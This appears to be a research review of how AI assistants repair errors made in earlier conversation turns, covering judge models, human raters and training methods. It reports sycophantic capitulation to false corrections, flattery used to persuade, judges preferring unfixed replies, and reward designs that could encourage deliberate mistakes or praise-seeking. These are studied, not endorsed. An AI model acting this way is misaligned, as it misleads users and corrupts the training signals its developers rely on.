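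### Could training for accuracy be enough?

A model might learn to repair errors without any of the 180 pairs. In the 9,000 pairs with clean histories, accurate replies are presumably preferred more often. A reward model that learned from these pairs to score accurate replies higher in general could score the 25th above the 18th even after a flawed history.

But clean histories also reward agreement with earlier turns, because a reply that contradicts a correct answer is usually wrong. After an error, accuracy and agreement conflict. Pairs with flawed histories can show which should take priority, but clean histories can't, because the two rarely conflict in them.

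Earlier results are mixed. The gains from Tsui's fine-tuning carried over from other subjects to mathematics, but the training examples contained corrections. When Feng and colleagues rewarded only correct solutions, it was unpredictable whether a model would admit its failures. GPT-5.2 scored lower when requests were split across messages, which shows that accuracy on single messages doesn't fully carry over to conversations.

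The cancellation is proved for the Bradley–Terry model and for DPO, and the counts follow from the assumed rates. Those rates have not been measured directly in ordinary preference data. Researchers could estimate them by checking the earlier assistant turns in an existing dataset for errors and marking which final replies repair those errors. Comparing the marks with the raters' votes would show how often raters favor the repair.

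Measuring transfer would require training two copies of an assistant, one on the full dataset and one without the pairs that show the contrast, and testing how often each repairs errors. *TurnWise* (2026) describes a related experiment that added multi-turn pairs to the usual preference data for Olmo 3 7B. The two replies in each pair again come from a stronger and a weaker model, so they differ in much more than repair. Any improvement in repair could therefore come from a general gain in handling conversations.

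## Do human raters and judge models prefer the reply that repairs the error?

Judge models often fail to detect that one reply fixes an error and another keeps it, and may then choose the more polished reply. People respond well when a chatbot explains and corrects a mistake they already know about, but without outside feedback they are bad at noticing that an assistant is wrong.

### Fixed answers that lose the comparison

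The most direct evidence comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who planted errors in o3's answers to test user feedback. They used Gemini 3 Flash to make four wrong versions of each of 500 answers, mostly about programming and mathematics. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one left out a necessary detail, one replaced a name or number with a related wrong one, and one reversed a condition (for example, so that software would install only for users who weren't administrators). Annotators checked 64 of the 2,000 altered answers and judged 92% of those to be wrong.

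When a simulated user explained the fix, Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, rose from 49.2% to 80.8% according to the paper's tables, but from 42.7% to 77.9% according to its text. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model that checked the fixes, also compared each revision made with feedback to the one made without it. It received the user's request and both revisions in random order, but not the feedback, and it could declare a tie. On planted errors, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%. This preference may be reasonable, because both revisions usually fixed the error and the judge could choose on other grounds. The table therefore covers only cases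 in which the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other didn't.

| Revising model and data | Cases | Judge chose the fixed reply | Judge chose the unfixed reply | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

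The judge chose the unfixed reply nearly twice as often as the fixed one for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions in real conversations. The noticing rate in preference labels like these would fall below break-even, so training on them would teach an assistant to leave errors alone.

The results for real conversations are less certain because people often disagreed with the model about which replies were fixed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, where a complaint such as "that's wrong" doesn't reveal the right answer. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes in real conversations may have been sound choices.

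The experiment also differs from repair in a conversation. Both revisions replaced the flawed answer, so the judge compared two candidate answers instead of two later replies to a visible mistake. The revising models were told not to mention the revision, which ruled out acknowledging the error. In a real conversation, the judge could see the wrong answer, which might alert it to the error or make the error seem already accepted.

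### Why the judge prefers the unfixed reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that models are bad at judging what they can't fix unaided. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash choose between revisions Qwen3-8B had made with and without feedback, in cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed reply 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. When judging its own revisions, Qwen3-8B chose the fixed reply in 67.6% of cases, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

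A small trial with another model, GPT-OSS-20B, also fits this explanation. When only GPT-OSS-20B's revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose that revision 95.2% of the time. Errors that a weaker model misses may be obvious to a much stronger judge. The problem is greatest when the judge and the model it judges have similar abilities, as they may when a developer uses its best model to grade that model's own replies.

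But the judge's inability to recognize the error can't fully explain its choices. In another comparison, it saw o3's original answer beside the spoiled version, with the planted error as almost the only difference. It chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. The full set had about 3,000 pairs, including creative writing, and the judge failed to choose the original in roughly 46 of them. Even if all 46 were among the 205 cases in the table's first row, it would still have recognized the correct answer in more than three-quarters of those cases. Yet when it compared the two revisions, which also differed in other ways, it chose the fixed reply in only 54.6% of those 205 cases.

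The judge can therefore often pick the correct reply when the error is the only difference between the two, but it misses the error when the replies also differ in other ways. Style appears to be one of the differences that interfere. Revisions made without feedback changed less of the content than those made with it, and more often changed tone, length or formatting.

The researchers tried to combine the two kinds of improvement by having Gemini 3 Flash revise its unfixed answers again, both with and without feedback. The judge preferred the version without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time.

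There are no human verdicts to compare with those of the judge models. In a small trial, annotators found the comparisons very difficult because the replies were long, the errors were small and the subjects required expert knowledge. This suggests that people could miss the same errors as the judge models, but it doesn't show which replies they would prefer.

### Finding the faulty turn

To reward repair, a judge has to find the error in an earlier turn. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of conversations about machine-learning papers, medical research and company reports. One conversation in each pair had a flaw in exactly one turn. The judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and it got credit only if all three were right.

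GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations. The seven types of flaw included contradicting an earlier correct statement, inventing an answer, forgetting an instruction and guessing what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The researchers kept 652 of 1,200 pairs after automatic checks and some human review. They dropped pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, and also the hardest 5%, which were the most likely to have wrong labels.

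They then rated judges and pairs on the same scale, using the Bradley–Terry model. A judge with rating *R*ⱼ gets a pair with difficulty *R*ₚ right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₚ − *R*ⱼ)/400)).

The 21 judges' ratings ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the middle at 1510. The hardest type of flaw was guessing at an ambiguous question, with a median difficulty of 1525. On a pair of that difficulty, the formula implies success rates of about 92% for Gemini, 48% for Opus and 1% for gpt-oss-20b. Invented answers were much easier, with a median difficulty of 849, which implies success rates above 99% for Gemini, about 98% for Opus and about 38% for gpt-oss-20b.

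The judges' ranking barely changed when they no longer had to name the type of flaw. None of four rewritten prompts brought Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of the older Opus 4.6. Judges did better on conversations they had written. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, it rose from eleventh place to third, and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh.

Tang and colleagues also had judges score conversations one at a time from 1 to 10, much as a reward model scores each reply separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the flawless conversations over 4 points more on average than the flawed ones, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

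RankJudge tests whether judges can find a flaw, but it doesn't test whether they reward an assistant for repairing it. Its definition of self-contradiction suggests one benefit of acknowledging an error, because the assistant in the flawless conversations had to say so if its position changed. If an assistant changes the date of Thanksgiving from the 18th to the 25th without comment, a judge who doesn't know the date may see only a contradiction. Saying that the earlier date was wrong would at least make the change look deliberate.

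### Agreement with the labels in preference data

*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of final-turn replies, the usual form of preference data. The conversations had at least four user messages and came from three public collections, HH-RLHF, WildFeedback and Nectar. The study measured how often a judge chose the reply labeled as better. GPT-4o saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and was counted as correct only if it chose that reply both times.

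With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 55.7% of HH-RLHF's test pairs and on about 75% of the pairs from each of the other collections. Three reward models, which score each reply separately and so aren't affected by the order of the replies, agreed with 63% to 69% of the HH-RLHF test labels, where guessing would give 50%. Longer conversations weren't always harder to judge. In conversations with at least seven user messages, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.6% to 53.3% on HH-RLHF's training pairs but rose from 75.8% to 79.7% on Nectar.

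AMULET has the judge first label what each turn does, such as asking a question, thanking the assistant or giving feedback. If the judge's verdict still depends on the order of the replies, it compares them on qualities such as truthfulness, relevance and clarity. These steps raised GPT-4o's success rate on the HH-RLHF test pairs from 55.7% to 62.6%. Labeling a user's message as negative feedback might help a judge recognize that the next reply should repair something, but AMULET didn't separately test conversations with flawed earlier replies.

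These percentages measure agreement with the original raters, who could be wrong. HH-RLHF's workers did little fact-checking, so a judge that caught an error they had missed would score lower. Ramnath and colleagues also found a notable number of pairs in which the two replies were equivalent or equally plausible. A judge with higher agreement is therefore not necessarily better at rewarding repair.

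### What annotators say they reward

Raters may also favor replies that agree with the user, whether or not those replies are correct, and training on such choices could make models capitulate more often. Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined features that might influence raters, including politeness, persuasiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Wang and colleagues cite that paper among earlier work in which style and sycophancy substantially influenced both people and judge models.

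Their own analysis of *HelpSteer2-Preference* seems to suggest the opposite. They used a language model to identify what annotators discussed in 6,618 written explanations, one for each comparison. Annotators mentioned correctness in 61.4% of the explanations and sycophantic features in only 1.4%. Most of that 1.4% was about matching the user's writing style. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs came up in 0.3% of explanations, and agreement with implied beliefs in 0.03%.

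The annotators' written reasons can't settle whether agreement influenced their choices. An annotator may like a reply because it agrees with the user, not realize it, and write that the reply was more helpful, a reason the model found in 77.5% of the explanations. Annotators also had guidelines on what to value, so anyone who chose for another reason had some incentive not to say so. And many requests probably contained no opinion to agree with, in which case 1.4% of all explanations could be a larger share of those where agreement was possible. A stronger test would have people choose between replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user.

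The low figure may also be partly real, because the guidelines discouraged sycophancy. Annotators were told to rank correctness above formatting and clarity, search the internet when unsure, and favor replies that challenge a false premise. These instructions would help an assistant that stands by a correct answer.

The guidelines favor a repair when the annotator notices the error, but can work against it otherwise. If only one reply is correct, the annotator should mark it as "much better", the strongest preference available. If the replies seem equal apart from length, the annotator should choose the shorter one. An annotator who misses the error could therefore reject a repair because its explanation looks unnecessary.

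### How people respond to errors and apologies

People don't easily learn that an assistant is unreliable just by talking to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered, discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for one option, and could then change their answers. Some had an assistant that was always right in the first four conversations, and others had one that was always wrong.

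When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and a record of being right gave no advantage. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Raters of preference data usually don't learn whether they chose the correct reply, so they resemble the participants who received no feedback. But the assistants in the study were instructed to persuade, and participants were told not to look anything up. Raters who can look up a fact, such as the date of Thanksgiving, should do better.

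When people already know about an error, they tend to prefer an admission that explains it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and the user noticed. The participants then chose between apologies that were each followed by the same correct answer. In one conversation, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, and participants preferred an explanation that it had overlooked the time zone to a bare "I'm sorry" or an apology for the inconvenience.

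People's preferences depended on the mistake. They preferred an apology that recognized the harm after a career suggestion based on a gender stereotype, but had no clear preference after an invented citation. Of the reasons people gave for rejecting explanations, 19% were about unnecessary information and 12% were about excuses or shifting the blame.

Every apology in those comparisons came with a successful fix, so the choices don't show how much people value the fix itself. Ashktorab and colleagues included a conversation in which the chatbot insisted on its mistake, but only to check that participants were paying attention. They evidently expected anyone reading carefully to reject it.

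Apologies may also keep people in a conversation. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reports that, in students' conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot's apologies for errors were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement, while plainly wrong or contradictory answers predicted less engagement. It is unclear which causes which, because students who keep going also give ChatGPT more chances to make mistakes and apologize.

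Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which a friendly chatbot called Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, an expert chatbot or a webpage later corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy when Drew made the correction (5.59 out of 7) than when the expert chatbot (4.79) or the webpage (4.76) did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern.

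Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their comparison supports only the conclusion that self-correction did less damage than correction by someone else, because there was no group in which the claim went uncorrected. An assistant that doesn't mention its mistake might receive even higher ratings from users who never discover it, so training on those ratings could still favor silence.

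## Which training methods reward repair?

The most effective methods have a model write its own replies to a conversation that already contains errors, then score those replies against a standard that doesn't depend on the conversation, such as a known answer. Most of these methods assume that the user's corrections are true. Training on both true and false corrections makes a model more selective about which ones it accepts, but in the main test this worked much better on safety questions than on factual ones.

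### Training only the last reply

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained small models on conversations that had already gone wrong. Their method, RLSTA (reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors), scores only the last reply. It is meant to reduce what they call contextual inertia, a model's tendency to keep following the reasoning in its earlier replies even when new facts contradict it. They used GPT-4o to rate how closely each final reply followed the reasoning of the reply before it. The ratings were mostly high, and about as high in conversations that ended with a wrong answer as in those that ended with a right one.

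The researchers also used GPT-4o to look for the cause of each wrong final answer. It attributed roughly 70% to 90% of them to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. This range covers only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it got all the facts at once. Finding an error in an earlier reply doesn't prove that removing that reply would have corrected the final answer. Li and colleagues recovered only about a seventh of the loss by removing earlier replies, though with other models and tasks.

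For training, Chen and colleagues split 800 grade-school math problems into conversations. In some, the user adds facts one at a time. In others, the user starts with a full set of facts, some of them wrong, and then corrects them. The researchers kept a conversation only if

average accuracy with all the facts in one message > average accuracy after the conversation.

This left 500 or 600 conversations per model in which the model could do better than it had. For each one, the model writes eight versions of the last reply, and training makes the versions that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

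*R* = *R*ᵥ + *R*ₛ/8.

The correctness reward *R*ᵥ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The anchor reward *R*ₛ measures how likely the untrained model would have been to write the same reply if it had received all the correct facts in one message, *f*. For a reply made up of *n* pieces of text, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

*R*ₛ = [π_ref(*y*₁ | *f*) × π_ref(*y*₂ | *f*, *y*₁) × … × π_ref(*y*ₙ | *f*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]^(1/*n*).

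This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give about 0.80. If the last one drops to 0.1, the result falls to about 0.42. Dividing *R*ₛ by 8 ensures that a right answer scores above the group's average whenever any of the eight answers is wrong.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the total cost of a course of physical therapy and adds the details over several messages. The assistant invents an insurance policy that covers 80% of the cost. When the user gives the hourly rate, the untrained model applies the invented discount and answers $600, while the trained model correctly answers $3,000. The anchor reward is higher for the correct reply because a model that had seen only the user's facts would be unlikely to mention insurance.

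For the same reason, the anchor reward probably discourages a model from acknowledging its errors. A model that never saw the invented policy would be unlikely to write "I was wrong to assume insurance", so that sentence would lower the score slightly.

The table shows accuracy on math problems. "Correctness only" uses the same training without the anchor reward.

| Model | Facts added: before | Facts added: RLSTA | Facts corrected: before | Facts corrected: DPO | Facts corrected: correctness only | Facts corrected: RLSTA |
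|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 71.5% | 60.3% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 52.2% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% | 90.3% | 81.4% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% | 64.9% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

When the user corrected facts, the correctness reward alone produced most of the gain. Adding the anchor raised accuracy by at most 2 more points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by about 1. The anchor helped more when the user added facts, raising accuracy by a further 4 to 8 points.

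DPO lowered accuracy on corrected facts for all four models. This is surprising because each preference pair compared a right reply with the model's own wrong one after the same conversation, a contrast that ordinary preference data seldom contains. One possible reason is that the preferred replies were answers to a single message with all the facts, so they may have been unlike anything the model would write after a long conversation. The training sets were also small, so the result doesn't rule out that DPO could help with better pairs.

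The training covered only math, but all four models also became more accurate on programming requests that arrived in pieces. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these rose from 37% to 55%. The anchor reward worked about as well without the correctness reward, although the researchers had still used known answers to select the conversations.

When the user corrects facts in these tests, the original error is the user's own. The assistant's first answer may have been right for the facts it had, so the test measures something closer to updating an answer than to admitting a mistake. Every correction is true, so a model could do well by always accepting the latest message. After training, the models still followed good earlier reasoning closely and followed bad reasoning less, so they had learned to be somewhat selective. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the models would reject a false correction.

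### Practicing on self-made conversations

In RLSTA, Qwen2.5-3B generated the conversations used to train all four models, so the histories were on-policy only for that model. This seems to have made little difference, since Llama-3.2-3B averaged 49.8% after training on Qwen's conversations and 50.0% after training on its own. The final replies were always on-policy, because each model generated its own during training.

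*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the whole conversation and trains its earlier replies as well as its final answer. After each reply, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the conversation without any previous assistant turns and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, so the model learns to reply as if its earlier mistakes weren't there. For the final answer, the copy is also given the complete request in one message.

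Qwen2.5-7B's average score on split requests rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, even though the training did not reward right answers. Its scores on complete requests changed by at most 2.3 points. A possible drawback is that the copy has no access to useful earlier replies either, such as a draft of a program.

There is also a theoretical argument for self-made conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, compare a trained assistant, π, with the policy that produced its training conversations, π′. Let ε*ᵢ* be the average difference between their reply probabilities at turn *i*, measured on histories that π′ produced. If *J* is the expected total reward over *H* turns, and no single turn can earn or lose more than *R*ₘₐₓ, then

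|*J*(π) − *J*(π′)| ≤ *R*ₘₐₓ Σ (*H* − *i*) ε*ᵢ*, summed from *i* = 0 to *H* − 1.

The factor *H* − *i* appears because a different reply at turn *i* can affect the reward for that turn and every later one. If the difference has the same size ε at every turn, the limit is *R*ₘₐₓ ε *H*(*H* + 1)/2. This equals 28 *R*ₘₐₓ ε for 7 turns and 105 *R*ₘₐₓ ε for 14, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the limit.

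In the researchers' example, a math tutor makes a small logical error in its first turn. A real student would point it out or get confused, and the conversation would no longer resemble the expert lessons in the training data. An assistant trained only on those lessons has never practiced recovering from its own errors, so it may make further mistakes. If it had held its own conversations during training, it would have encountered some of them.

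The bound doesn't prove that this happens. It limits how large the difference in reward can be, and the actual difference may be far smaller. It also counts every departure from the training conversations, including improvements. The growth can't stay quadratic indefinitely, because two reward totals over *H* turns can't differ by more than 2*HR*ₘₐₓ.

The quadratic bound is also looser than necessary for Wang and colleagues' own experiments, which give a single reward at the end. In that case, the same proof gives a bound of *R*ₘₐₓ Σ ε*ᵢ*, which grows linearly with conversation length if ε stays the same. Fixed conversations can also contain errors, as the flawed histories in ordinary preference datasets show.

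### When the simulated user accepts mistakes

An assistant that practices on its own conversations needs a simulated user. Wang and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for the difference between simulated and real users. They worry most about simulated users who agree too easily. If the assistant makes a bad edit to a document, a real user would ask for another, but a simulated one might praise it. The assistant would then get no practice at fixing the edit, and if the reward depended on the user's approval, it would learn to seek praise instead.

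To make the simulated user more realistic, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on example conversations. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, the assistant, on math tutoring and document editing. The editing score, BLEU, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the final document's wording matches a reference text.

| Training | Math accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
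| Fixed conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Live conversations, ordinary simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Live conversations, fine-tuned simulated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training on live conversations improved the assistant's math performance even when the simulated user was not fine-tuned. In editing, training with that simulated user made the assistant worse than it was before. Training with a fine-tuned simulated user reversed that decline, but the assistant scored 0.8 higher than it did with fixed conversations, a difference within the variation between runs.

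The paper describes the fine-tuned user model as matching human behavior, but that model learned from conversations in which a much larger Qwen model played the user. The larger model also played the user in the final tests and judged the math answers. Part of the gain could therefore come from practicing with an imitation of the user in the tests. The scores also cover only the end of each conversation, so they don't show how often the assistant repaired a mistake.

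### Earlier evidence from SCoRe

An older paper, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), more directly tested the value of training a model on its own errors. It compared SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, with fine-tuning on fixed pairs of wrong and corrected answers. In SCoRe, a model answers a problem, reads an instruction that its answer might contain an error, and tries again.

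A model can evidently learn to fix another model's mistakes without getting better at fixing its own. The two methods were about equally good at repairing programs that another model had written, with success rates of 60.6% for SCoRe and 59.8% for fine-tuning. But when Gemini 1.0 Pro had to improve its own programs, its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second after training with SCoRe, and fell from 56.1% to 54.3% after fine-tuning.

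On-policy practice wasn't enough by itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which earns as much reward on the training problems as correcting a mistake. SCoRe therefore starts by keeping the first answers close to the original model's and rewarding only the second. It then trains both attempts, adding a bonus for progress to the second:

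bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, fixing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2 and spoiling a right one costs 2. One risk is that, when α is above 1, a mistake followed by a repair earns more in total than two right answers, which could encourage mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Flash's first answers on math problems nevertheless improved, from 52.6% right to 60.0%.

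Asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for errors lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On the programming problems, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces charts, uses a similar sequence. It first trains by comparing different second replies to the same first attempt, then trains both turns together. Using both stages worked better than using either alone.

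### Avoiding a decisive mistake and recovering from it

Rewarding right answers and practicing on self-made conversations both help little if the model almost never attempts a repair. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that act over many turns. It starts with ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an egg, where a program can calculate the shortest way to finish from any point. It defines a pivotal mistake as an action that lengthens that route or makes the task impossible.

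Three Qwen3 models made a pivotal mistake in 59% of 262 failed attempts. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30. The researchers replayed 72 of Qwen3-8B's failures with different kinds of help.

| Help given | Attempts that now succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| A new try at the pivotal turn | 7% |
| The right action at one later turn | 17% |
| The right action instead of the pivotal mistake | 59% |
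| The mistake left in place, then the right action for two turns | 58% |

Guiding the agent for two turns after the mistake worked almost as well as preventing the mistake. Ordinary on-policy distillation didn't teach this recovery. In this method, the model acts on its own, and a better-informed copy supplies target probabilities for the model's words. This training cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49% of all tasks.

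The reason is that a model can't learn much from an action it hardly ever tries. If the student takes the recovery action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and *w* is the training signal for each action, the expected push toward *a* is

*p*(*a*) × [*w*(*a*) − average *w*].

When *p*(*a*) is 0.01, the push is one hundredth of the difference in brackets. After ordinary distillation, the right action still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn, so a batch of eight attempts would usually not include it.

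PivotOPD uses a teacher model, usually a larger one, to supply the missing examples. The training works as follows:

1. The student attempts the task.
2. The teacher reads the whole attempt and its outcome, picks out turns where the student may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. If the student did something else, that turn counts as pivotal.
3. To teach prevention, a frozen copy of the student reads the better action as a hint and rescores what the student wrote. Training moves the student toward the copy's preferences.
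4. To teach recovery, the mistake stays in place. The teacher names the next useful action, the copy writes a reply that leads to it, and the student learns to produce that reply without the hint.

The copy writes the examples in the fourth step, so the student learns from recovery actions it would almost never have tried. The teacher's judgment is imperfect. In 78% of failed ALFWorld attempts, at least one turn the teacher marked was within one turn of the first pivotal mistake, compared with about 31% for turns chosen at random.

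PivotOPD had the best average results among 14 training methods on household tasks, online shopping and questions that require a search engine. Qwen3-1.7B completed 73.7% of the household tasks after training with PivotOPD, compared with 68.2% with the next-best method and 12.4% before training. The larger Qwen3-8B completed 93.0% with PivotOPD and 90.8% with the next-best method. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, PivotOPD raised a Nemotron model's success rate by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation.

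To test recovery itself, He and colleagues started the trained 8B models just after the 72 original mistakes. The model trained with PivotOPD recovered about nine times as often as the untrained model and more than three times as often as the one trained with ordinary distillation. Its recovery rate was 27 points higher than that of the model trained only on prevention.

The effect of recovery training on overall success is less clear. The 1.7B student completed 72.5% of household tasks with prevention training alone, only 1.2 points less than with both, but the researchers had strengthened the prevention training for that comparison. With recovery training alone, it completed 64.7%. In online shopping, adding recovery training raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

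These agents had to fix the state of a task rather than a conversation. PivotOPD rewards an agent for taking the wrong object out of the microwave, but not for telling anyone that it put the object there. No user corrects the agent, so the results don't show how it would respond to a correction.

### Training on true and false corrections

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) aimed to teach models to resist pressure without rejecting valid corrections. They had two small models debate trivia questions and branched each debate into several possible continuations. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for each right answer in the replies that followed. They then compared replies to the same debate history to create preference pairs, some of which favored keeping an answer and others changing it.

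Before balanced training, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when a user wrote, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" After the training, it stayed at 73%. Training only on examples of resistance also prevented the fall, but it lowered the accuracy of first answers to 44% on average, with large differences between runs. The stable accuracy after balanced training does not show that the model corrected its wrong answers.

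In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a test called DuET-PD to measure whether models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones when a user argues with them. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. Over three turns, the user then argues for a wrong option if the model was right, or for the right option if it was wrong. The arguments appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotion, or simply repeat the claim. The study used about half of the 2,246 questions for training and the rest for testing.

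Their training method, Holistic DPO, uses conversations with misleading arguments and conversations with valid ones. GPT-4o-mini writes a reply that rejects each misleading argument or accepts each valid one. The researchers pair this reply with Llama-3.1-8B's original reply and mark the new one as better. Another pair favors the right answer when the user asks the question again. The table compares Holistic DPO with prompting the model to be cautious and with training only on misleading arguments.

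| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: correction rate | Knowledge: capitulation rate | Safety: correction rate | Safety: capitulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Cautious prompt | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Resistance training only | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

After resistance training, the model rejected nearly all corrections, good or bad. Holistic DPO did much better on safety questions, where it cut the capitulation rate from 94% to 14% and barely changed the correction rate. With the same training, the model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions.

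The training raised accuracy after misleading arguments from 4% to 77% on safety questions, the best-known result from this work, but from 1% to 10% on knowledge questions. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), an article from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency that employs some of the researchers, gives the larger figure without mentioning that it applies only to safety questions. The article also compares the training to teaching a child critical thinking, which fits the safety results better than the knowledge results.

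The difference may depend on the model's knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their trained models changed an answer when they assigned a high probability to the alternative and a low one to their current answer. A model that uses this rule can reject a false correction only if those probabilities are accurate. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, and Holistic DPO didn't raise that share. On safety questions, the training raised first-answer accuracy from 72% to 89%, so the model may have learned to recognize safe options as well as to judge arguments.

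### How the methods compare

| Method | What supplies the training signal | Is the history on-policy? | Tested on false corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSTA | Known answers and the untrained model's probabilities with all the facts at once | Only for the model that wrote the conversations | No |
| MAIGO | A copy of the model that can't see its earlier replies | Yes | No |
| Calibrated Interactive RL (Wang and colleagues) | The final result of the conversation | Yes | No |
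| PivotOPD | Task results and a teacher's suggested actions | Yes | No |
| SCoRe | Known answers and a bonus for progress | Mostly | Only with a general hint that the answer might be wrong |
| Holistic DPO | Known answers and replies by GPT-4o-mini | Partly | Yes |

The evidence for training on conversations the model itself produced (on-policy histories) is mixed. Gemini did not learn to improve its own programs from fixed examples, yet RLSTA worked about as well with another model's conversations as with the model's own. This may be because the models in RLSTA still wrote their own final replies and received scores for them, while the fine-tuned Gemini only imitated examples. If so, developers may be able to reuse old conversations as long as the model writes new replies to them. That would save computing time, because generating new conversations at every training step takes more computation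 as the conversations get longer (*DRIFT*, 2026).

The gap in testing matters more for methods like RLSTA and MAIGO that train a model to drop its earlier reasoning, because a model also does this when it accepts a false correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that more readily adopted a user's position also learned more readily from a reliable source, and it recommended measuring both whenever a method changes either. Holistic DPO comes closest to meeting that standard, but its multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can carry a correction through to a plan or program that depends on it.

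## What helps a running conversation recover without retraining?

Changing the conversation text given to the model usually works better than telling it to ignore an earlier mistake. The main difficulty is finding the faulty text. Most of the evidence comes from small models and simulated users.

### Continue, restart or change one part

If an assistant's Thanksgiving plan has the wrong date, the user can continue the conversation, start a new one, or change only the faulty part. Continuing keeps the guest count and the shopping list, but also every message that treats the 18th as Thanksgiving. Starting over removes the error along with everything useful, and the model may make the same mistake again. Changing only the date and the arrangements that depend on it keeps the rest, but someone has to find the error first.

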